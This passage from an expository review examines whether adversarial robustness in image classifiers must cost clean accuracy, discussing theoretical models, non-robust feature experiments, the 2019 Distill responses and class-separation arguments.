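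In the worked example with a training budget of 0.06, each weak feature has an effective mean of 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, so adversarial training drops all 10,000 of them. Only x₁ remains, and clean accuracy falls from above 99% to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result for the soft-margin support vector machine, a common linear method, with slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d). Standard training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it an accuracy of p on both measures. The proof gives the mean of a weak feature's contribution to the loss as 2η − ε, but it should be ε − η. Adversarial training therefore drops a weak feature as soon as the budget exceeds η, the point at which an attacker can cancel the feature. With the theorem's budget of 2η, the attacker can make the feature equally strong evidence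 for the other class.

For normally distributed features with equal variance, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attacker. The best standard classifier gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean μ. The robust weight is proportional to μ − ε, or zero if that is negative. With a budget of 0.06, for example:

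| Mean of the feature | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

The strongest feature loses 6% of its weight, the middle one 60% and the weakest all of it. When features differ in strength, as they presumably do in photographs, raising the budget discards more of them, so clean accuracy should fall gradually. It did so when Tsipras and colleagues trained one kind of network on CIFAR-10, falling from 92.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0 to 89.6% at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255.

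They also tested the rule on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Adversarial training also cut the sum of the absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7.

### Which directions cost accuracy

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by discarding features, the loss should depend on how much those features contributed. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) concludes that, in models that add up separate features, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and can't exceed what those features contribute to accuracy.

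Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, go further and find directions that a developer can defend without lowering clean accuracy. They study linear classifiers with very many features and training examples. A fixed weighted sum of the features, plus some noise, determines the labels. In their "block feature model", they divide the features into groups and set how much each group's features vary, how much they matter to the label, how far an attacker can move them and how strongly adversarial training defends them. Defending a direction means including perturbations along it in training, which penalises any weight the classifier puts on that direction.

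With only one group and plenty of data, adversarial training barely changes clean or robust accuracy, because no feature is a safer choice than any other. With two groups, one more robust than the other, defending the fragile group more strongly raises clean error and lowers boundary error (correct answers that an attacker can overturn). Overall, robust accuracy improves when the test budget is small enough, but may not when it is larger.

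Changing an input in a direction perpendicular to the labelling rule leaves the label's probability unchanged. A classifier can still put some weight on these directions, for instance because of chance correlations in a finite training set, and that weight helps only the attacker. Tanner and colleagues found that a large enough training budget removes the vulnerability in these directions completely, so that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. In directions that do affect the label, robust accuracy peaks at a single training budget and falls beyond it. So even in a model with a real trade-off, adversarial training can provide some robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

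A similar distinction appears under ℓ2 attacks. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studies networks that learn new classification tasks from examples in their input, and gives a formula for the best robust classifier on each task when the two classes are normal distributions of the same shape. If the features are independent, the best standard weight for each is its mean divided by its variance. The best robust weight is its mean divided by the sum of its variance and τ, a number that grows with the attack budget.

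Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The second is the better predictor because it has little noise, and the standard classifier gives the two features weights of 1 and 20. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.25 lowers its accuracy to roughly 50%. The best robust classifier for that budget has τ = 0.19 and weights of 0.84 and 1. Its clean accuracy is 89% and its robust accuracy is 80%.

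If both variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. Kumano proves that the loss of clean accuracy is zero only in cases like this or when the budget is zero. Otherwise the loss remains even with unlimited data.

### Feature learning in neural networks

These results concern the best available classifier, usually a linear one. They don't show whether a neural network trained step by step would also stop relying on its fragile features. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved that a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images does.

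Each image consists of patches. A few contain a strong signal for the class, like a cat's ears, while many contain a weak one, like fur texture that a person would see as noise. The attacker can perturb the image enough to erase the weak signal but not the strong one.

Early in standard training, the network's response to each signal grows at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubes of the signal's strengths across patches. In one simulation, Li and Li put the strong signal in one patch at strength 2 and the weak signal in fifteen patches at strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The network therefore learns the weak signal first. The loss then becomes so small that training nearly stops before the network has learned much of the strong signal. Li and Li prove that such a network ends up with clean accuracy near 100% and robust accuracy near zero.

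Adversarial training begins the same way. But once the network responds strongly to the weak signal, the attack cancels that signal and the response to it stops growing. In the simulation, the attack budget was 1.2, which exceeds the weak signal's strength of 1 but leaves at least 0.8 of the strong signal. The response to the strong signal therefore keeps growing and eventually dominates. This switch happened after about 150 rounds of training, and until then the network had perfect clean accuracy and no robustness.

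This supports the proposed mechanism but not the claim that robustness has to lower accuracy. Li and Li put a strong signal in every image, so the adversarially trained network reaches nearly 100% on both measures. Discarding fragile features lowers accuracy only if the robust ones aren't enough to classify the images. The network is also much simpler than those used in practice, and the attack used to train it takes a single gradient step.

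*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. Its hypothesis is that every feature an attacker flips adds to the loss, and that non-robust features also interfere more with the other features the network stores.

### The premises of the theorem

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues needs an imperfect robust feature. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give 100% on both measures. When the robust feature is imperfect, the size of the loss depends on how much the fragile ones add. Tao and colleagues use a version of the model in which x₁ also follows a normal distribution, with mean y, and every feature has the same standard deviation σ. Suppose there are 3,333 weak features with η = 0.03, and the test budget is 0.06:

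- With σ = 1/3, the most accurate classifier is right almost 100% of the time on clean inputs and 0.1% of the time under attack. Using x₁ alone gives 99.9% and 99.8%, so robustness costs about a tenth of a point.
- With σ = 1, dropping the weak features lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1%.

The theorem also applies only if the budget is large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. For smaller budgets, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between a robust classifier's decision boundary and that of the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy. If the robust classifier is flexible enough, this distance is at most of order √ε, or order ε when the Bayes boundary is regular enough. The forced sacrifice, measured this way, therefore shrinks to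 zero as the budget ε does. But the result doesn't bound the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, or settle whether 8/255 counts as a small budget for photographs.

Unequal class sizes can be enough to cause a trade-off, even without fragile features. Dobriban and colleagues consider two normal distributions with equal variance in every direction and an ℓ2 attacker. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. If one is rarer, the best boundary for robust accuracy lies farther from the common class's centre than the best boundary for clean accuracy. In one of their examples, the class centres lie 1 unit either side of zero, one class makes up 20% of the data and the attack budget is 0.5. The best boundary for clean accuracy achieves 88.8% clean accuracy and 79.2% robust accuracy, while the best one for robust accuracy achieves 86.3% and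 81.4%. They prove that when class sizes are unequal, no classifier of any kind can maximise both, however much data it is trained on.

When three classes lie along a line, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one. If the region assigned to that class is narrower than twice the attacker's budget, an attacker can push every input in it across a boundary, so the classifier is more robust if it assigns the region to the neighboring classes instead. This can happen even when the classes are of similar size, such as 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so imbalance can't explain the loss of clean accuracy there, but some of its classes may still occupy narrow regions between others.

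For photographs, the most disputed premise is that the attacker can make typical members of one class look like members of another. Critics reply that real image classes are too far apart for that. Tsipras and colleagues address a related objection, that people seem to be both accurate and robust. They answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may still get some of their accuracy from such patterns and would lose it under adversarial training. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that the data force a choice.

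## Do fragile features carry real information?

The argument that the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness holds only if real photographs contain fragile features that help a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues put such features into their model by hand. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* also uses synthetic data, in which the fragile features are weaker and more numerous than the robust ones. Nobody can list a photograph's features by looking at it, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate the two kinds. They built new training sets in which, as far as they could manage, only one kind predicted the label, and then checked what a new network learned from them.

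### A training set of robust features

They began with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, and the network bases its answer on that list, so they treated these numbers as its features. To "robustify" a training image, say of a ship, they:

1. picked another training image at random, say of a frog;
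2. adjusted the frog picture over 1,000 gradient steps, until the network's features for it were close to its features for the ship;
3. saved the result with the label "ship".

The rest of the picture comes from the starting image, the frog. Because the starting images are chosen at random, these leftover features should not predict the label across the dataset.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with features from a standard network. The control images still look like their starting images, so most appear to have the wrong label. The team then applied standard training to each set and tested the resulting networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

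| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a network that was fairly robust at the smaller budget, even though it never trained against an attack. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure alone doesn't produce robustness. The same pattern appeared when the new network had a different architecture from the first, so the images probably don't just encode the first network's weights.

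The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 62% on test images rebuilt the same way, but 48% on ordinary ones.

### Training on mislabelled images

The control set suggests that a network can learn from patterns people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly with adversarial examples. They trained a standard classifier and chose a target class for each training image. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on each image to make the classifier predict the target class, keeping the ℓ2 norm of the change to at most 0.5. They labeled each altered image with its target class, so to a person the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong. Finally, they trained a new network on these pairs alone and tested it on unaltered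 images with their true labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, they drew each target at random from all the classes, so the label has nothing to do with what the picture shows. In the fixed-target set, each class's target is the next class in the dataset's list, so birds are labeled "cat" and cats are labeled "deer". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

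| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is lower, but it's the stronger evidence. In that training set, the visible shape of a cat always comes with the label "deer". A network that learned this rule would call ordinary test cats deer and score close to zero. To label an ordinary cat correctly, the network must have learned the faint cat patterns that PGD added to pictures of birds, and it must rely on them even though it was trained to label the visible shape "deer". The network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

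Ilyas and colleagues also scored this network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat, and its accuracy was only 16.2%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the result reversed, and a new network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Such small perturbations hardly change a robust network's features, so the new network had little to learn from except the visible content.

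Others have repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got lower scores. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports 46.8% and 21.9%. All four figures are above chance, but the size of the effect depends on details of the set-up.

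### Could robust features explain the result?

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments in August 2019. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations had added some robust signal to the random-target set. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. After the attack, images labelled "cat" average +0.1 and images labelled "dog" average −0.1, so a robust feature now slightly predicts the label. With fixed targets, the images labelled "cat" are all dogs and average −0.9 after the attack, so the feature still strongly indicates the class opposite their label.

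Goh measured the leak by training a linear classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target set and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target set. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the total for Restricted ImageNet, so the leak could account for more of the result than the comment implies. Goh's estimate is also a lower bound, since more complex robust features might do better. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern and said it was one of their reasons for making the fixed-target set. Goh found no leak in that set and agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy from training on it.

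Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training images. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, unaltered and with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In Wallace's account, wrong labels from a trained network carry information about that network, and the second network partly copies the first.

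Engstrom and colleagues replied that they too had meant copying features, and that copying could help on new images only if the copied features were useful. This seems right, but Wallace's experiment does show that a feature isn't necessarily fragile just because a network can learn it from wrong labels. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, the second can learn to associate green with frogs, and a tiny perturbation won't remove the green. The fixed-target set points to non-robust features because only a small perturbation connects each image to its label.

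*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) examines a loophole in the formal definition, which also admits mixtures of a robust feature and a useless fragile one. Comparing frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10, Goh found no single basic direction in the data that was clearly both useful and fragile. Adding up many fragile directions, each slightly predictive, did produce such a feature, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The fixed-target experiment can distinguish this kind of feature from a mixture. With a mixture, the attack would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images.

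### Adversarial examples with no usable signal

A new network learns nothing from some adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a target network and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the right one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

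Nakkiran then built fixed-target training sets from both kinds of example:

| Perturbations (ℓ∞ 8/255) | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Examples that fool only one network | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The second network learned the visible content and almost nothing else. Even with ordinary PGD, the visible content had more influence than the perturbations, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found with a small ℓ2 budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, Nakkiran's PGD network relied slightly more on the perturbations, scoring 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. So networks don't always favour fragile features over robust ones when the two conflict.

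Nakkiran also made a dataset that has no fragile features by any reasonable geometric standard. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. Once it had memorised them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. This fragility came from overfitting and did not improve accuracy on new images.

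Engstrom and colleagues answered that useful features still cause some adversarial examples, so fixing flaws in networks won't eliminate them all. They also said Nakkiran's examples support the link they had drawn between features and transfer. In their own tests, another network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the fixed-target set. If the link holds, networks should learn nothing from examples that don't transfer, which is what Nakkiran found.

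Crawford and colleagues used this link to estimate how often ordinary attacks exploit shared features rather than flaws in one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and measured how far each adversarial example shifted the copies' average output. A score of 0 means no shift, and 1 is the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful PGD examples scored below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, the usual test budget. Ordinary PGD at the usual budget therefore works almost entirely through features that separately trained networks share. But Nakkiran searched for isolated flaws at that budget and found them on nearly every image.

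### Self-supervised learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting labels is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. An artificial mark stamped on every picture of a cat would also predict "cat". They propose that a real feature should also help in self-supervised learning, where a network first trains on images without labels. They tried three such methods, which train a network to match differently altered copies of one picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's internal features.

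They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the feature-matching procedure and divided the accuracy from each version by the accuracy from the original images. Across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features kept 0.645 of the original accuracy under supervised training but only 0.141 when the network had learned by removing noise.

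This is a fair objection to calling these features "real" in every sense, but a weaker objection to the claim about accuracy. In the non-robust pictures, the visible content comes from one image and the faint pattern from another. Training a network to fill in patches gives it little incentive to preserve the faint pattern, whether or not the pattern predicts the label. The trade-off concerns classifiers trained with labels, and for them the patterns predict the classes of new, unaltered photographs.

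In the same paper, Li and colleagues also extracted fragile features from self-supervised networks, and this result matters more for the idea that the data force a choice. Features from the method that matches altered copies gave a new network 60.0% accuracy when it was trained by that same method, but only 18.7% under supervised training. Which fragile features a network uses therefore depends partly on how it is trained. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives another example. It examines defences that make it harder to reconstruct training images from a model, and finds that vulnerability to adversarial examples rose in proportion to the gain in privacy. It attributes both changes to a shift towards non-robust features, though this evidence is a correlation.

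### The robustified set under stronger tests

Li and colleagues also doubted the robustness that comes from the robustified set. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they measured 18.9% robust accuracy with AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with PGD. In an ℓ∞ test at 4/255, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 14.35% to 12.37%. The stronger attack thus lowers robust accuracy by only a few points. The better-known figure of 48% is higher mostly because it was measured at a smaller budget of 0.25.

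Ordinary training choices made a larger difference. Adding random flips and crops of the training images raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 8.2% to 19.5%. Self-supervised training on a robustified set gave almost no robustness. The method that matches altered copies of an image had 0.23% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255.

In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, standard training on a robustified set gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training. The network trained on the robustified set had learned fragile features, although the set was supposed to contain none. At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful attacks on this network also shifted the output of its copies by a clear margin, which indicates that they worked through shared features rather than flaws like the ones Nakkiran found.

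### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Springer and colleagues had proposed that this could happen because robust and non-robust features are entangled, so that images containing a large pattern usually contain its fragile parts too. For example, a robust feature might respond to the whole shape of a dog and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The texture is a real part of the dog, but an attacker can alter it with a much smaller change than the shape would require.

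To test this, they trained networks on the relabelled sets, where only non-robust features should help, and evaluated them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were separate, a network trained on the random-target set should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10 images that they had robustified with ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1.

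Leaked robust features could explain some of that, so the fixed-target set again gives the cleaner test. On CIFAR-10, its scores were 11% to 14%, which is weak evidence because they are only just above chance. On ImageNet-9, which has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet but smaller images, the scores were 22% to 24%, against a chance level of 11%. This result is harder to dismiss because any robust features the network had learned would have led it to the wrong class.

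Crawford and colleagues took the network trained on robustified images and used its features to build another set by the same procedure. Like images built from a standard network, the new images looked like their random starting images and bore little visible resemblance to their labels. They conclude that a training set cannot force a network to use robust features, because standard training can pick out the fragile parts of those features instead. This weakens the original interpretation of the robustified set, that its images contain robust features and little else of use. It does not affect the fixed-target result.

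### How much accuracy the fragile features add

Non-robust features can explain many adversarial examples without causing a trade-off. They cause one only if they add accuracy beyond what robust features provide, which the relabelled sets don't measure. A network that reaches 43.7% accuracy from faint patterns may be using information that shapes and colours also carry. Some overlap is likely because robust and non-robust features are entangled.

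The robustified set doesn't measure it either. Its clean accuracy was 10 points below that of the original images, but the control set, which kept the non-robust features, also lost almost 8 points, so the two sets differ by only about 2 points. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the robustified set scored higher than the control, at 84.5% versus 81.5%.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights instead of to its images. Earlier work had found that SAM brings some robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Crawford and colleagues found that it mostly removes isolated flaws. With SAM, the average perturbation needed to move shared features stayed at about 3/255, the same as with standard training, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255. SAM raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and at 8/255 robust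 accuracy remained below 1%. The robustness gained without lowering clean accuracy was therefore small, and the larger gains came from adversarial training, which makes the network use different features.

The most direct recent measurement comes from *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the random-target experiment on five medical image datasets with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. All five networks did well above chance. On tissue slides, for example, accuracy was 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%. The study did not include the fixed-target version, so some of the accuracy above chance could come from leakage of the kind Goh described.

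Mouton and colleagues also compared standard networks with TRADES networks of the same architecture, after searching extensively for good settings for each. TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points, including drops from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. It raised robust accuracy from almost zero to between 57% and 74%. When they blurred the test images, added noise or corrupted them in other ways, the TRADES networks were more accurate than the standard ones on four of the five datasets. On retinal scans, the standard network fell to 27.7%, while the TRADES network scored 60.9%. The fragile features seem to help only when new images closely resemble the training images.

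We would expect these losses if standard networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features. But TRADES may also have failed to learn available robust features because of its training procedure or too little data, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which ignoring a useful but fragile feature doesn't lower accuracy, because the other feature is enough. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the remaining feature isn't enough, so accuracy falls. Finding useful fragile features in photographs doesn't show which case photographs resemble.

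## The view that an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that an image classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. They measured how far apart the classes in common image datasets are and proved that, at such distances, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. If they are right, the loss of clean accuracy comes from how people train networks, not from the data.

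### Distances between classes

Classes are r-separated if every image is at least 2r away from every image of a different class. The distance is doubled because an attacker can alter either image. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by no more than twice the attacker's budget, the attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them, which no classifier can label correctly for both. At larger distances, no altered cat picture can match an altered dog picture.

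Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images in ℓ∞, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. For each training image and each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for the training images and for the test images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Test budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
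|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The CIFAR-10 minimum of 0.212 equals 54 pixel levels, so any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in at least one of their 3,072 values. Changing both images by 8 levels can close a gap of only 16. SVHN has the smallest margin, and its training minimum of 0.094 excludes three of the 73,257 images. Two were copies of one picture, labelled "1" and "5", and the third was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates with conflicting labels.

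### A perfect classifier for separated classes

For r-separated classes, a simple rule is accurate and robust. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. The members of a class are all the images that could belong to it, not just those in the training set.

Suppose an image x belongs to class y, and an attacker changes it to x′, which is at most r away.

1. Since x is itself a member of class y, the distance from x′ to class y is at most r.
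2. Any member z of another class is at least 2r from x. Going from x to z by way of x′ can't be shorter than going directly, so the distance from x′ to z is at least 2r − r = r.
3. Class y is therefore at least as close to x′ as any other class. For any budget below r it is strictly closer, and the rule gives the right answer.

If the 54-level minimum held for every possible photograph, an altered CIFAR-10 cat would be within 8 levels of the nearest cat and at least 46 levels from the nearest picture of anything else.

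Yang and colleagues write the rule with one score per class, the distance to that class divided by r. Moving an image changes its distance to a class by no more than the size of the move, so each score changes at a rate of at most 1/r. A function whose rate of change is limited in this way near each data point is called locally Lipschitz. On an unaltered image, the true class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. After a change of size r, the true class's score is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. The boundary between classes can be as winding as the data require, as long as the scores change slowly near the images.

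Such data can contain features that are useful but fragile. In the two-feature example of Ilyas and colleagues, training with any standard loss function produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the boundary that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Separated samples from overlapping classes

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which rules out high accuracy on both measures, assumes a different kind of data. Yang and colleagues point out that in this data the weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, and the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign. Any input could therefore have come from either class, so the classes are not r-separated for any r. The theorem also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class averages on each weak feature, but in the image datasets the budget is less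 than half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

But this second comparison is between a distance separating averages and a distance separating individual images. Individual draws from the Tsipras model are far apart too, because the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference on any single feature, and among thousands of noisy features at least one nearly always differs a lot. Among 50,000 draws from the worked example with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by about 4.4 on some feature, roughly 70 times the budget of 0.06. The corresponding ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 7. A sample from the Tsipras model would therefore pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though the trade-off in that model is provable.

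Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions while they measured only samples, so their results don't prove that perfect accuracy on all photographs is possible. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore be achievable. But a test set drawn from the Tsipras model would contain no close pairs either. Their experiment with random labels is more informative. The distances between classes shrank when they assigned labels at random, so images with the same true label do tend to lie closer together. In the Tsipras model, shuffling the labels would hardly change the distances. Photographs are evidently not much like that model, though their classes could still overlap.

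To check whether ordinary networks can represent a robust and accurate function, they also gave the training program access to the test images. A WideResNet-40-10 then scored 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and 100.00% and 99.90% on SVHN. The architecture is evidently flexible enough to fit those images robustly. But the network was trained with the test labels, and a large enough network could presumably also memorise a sample from the Tsipras model, then fail on a new sample.

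### How far the best robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues' argument for accurate and robust classifiers allows two classes to overlap. They bound the maximum distance, not just the average, between the most robust boundary and the Bayes boundary. The bound is √ε, or ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. They assume that the likelier class becomes more dominant at a steady rate with distance from the Bayes boundary.

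A rough calculation shows where √ε comes from. Suppose the robust classifier assigns the less likely class to a region that extends a distance t past the Bayes boundary, and we reassign a ball of radius about t inside that region.

- The ball's volume is proportional to t^d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the likelier class's advantage there is proportional to t. The change therefore avoids errors in proportion to t^(d+1).
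- The ball's surface is a new boundary that an attacker can exploit. The vulnerable shell has thickness ε, so the added errors are proportional to ε·t^(d−1).

If t² is much larger than ε, the change avoids more errors than it adds, so the original classifier can't have been the most robust one. The distance t is therefore at most of order √ε.

The previous bound, by two of the same researchers, was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.031, that comes to 0.999, which is almost uninformative because pixel values run from 0 to 1. The new bound uses the square root of 0.031, which is 0.18. Both bounds also contain constants that nobody has measured for photographs, and in the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

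The new bounds still don't show that anyone could learn such a classifier. For a finite training set, Morris and colleagues' result needs about ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, that number has more than 6,900 digits, while the training set has 50,000 images. Photographs don't fill the space of possible pixel values, so the real requirement may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

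### Accuracy on training images and new images

Experiments can test how well robust networks learn from a realistic amount of data. Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and compared its accuracy on training and test images. They ran each experiment once and measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
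|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The adversarially trained network shows hardly any trade-off on the training images. It labels 99.8% of them correctly, and 93.5% under attack. On new images, its clean accuracy is 16 points lower and its robust accuracy is 50 points lower.

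In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the networks whose scores changed most slowly were the most robust, but they had some of the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. In linear models, by contrast, making the scores change more slowly tends to widen the margin and improve generalisation. Yang and colleagues see these gaps as a failure of current training methods to generalise. The results fit that view, but the gaps would also arise if the classes overlapped and a large network memorised its training examples.

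They then tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on the test images.

| Dataset | Training | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Standard | 95.9% / 2.7% | 96.7% / 1.5% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.7% / 54.2% | 93.1% / 57.9% |
| SVHN | TRADES, weight 3 | 91.9% / 54.4% | 94.1% / 62.4% |
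| SVHN | TRADES, weight 6 | 91.8% / 58.1% | 93.5% / 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.8% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% / 43.5% | 85.2% / 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, weight 3 | 85.6% / 46.6% | 86.4% / 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% / 48.6% | 84.7% / 52.3% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, dropout improved both clean and robust accuracy for every robust method. With TRADES at a weight of 3, it narrowed the clean-accuracy gap with standard training from 4.0 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy for every method but raised robust accuracy only for TRADES. Robust accuracy fell slightly for adversarial training and by 1.5 points for robust self-training. The highest clean accuracy among the robust CIFAR-10 networks was still 7.4 points below standard training. Better generalisation helps, but dropout recovered only a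 small part of the lost clean accuracy.

### Classifiers that are too simple

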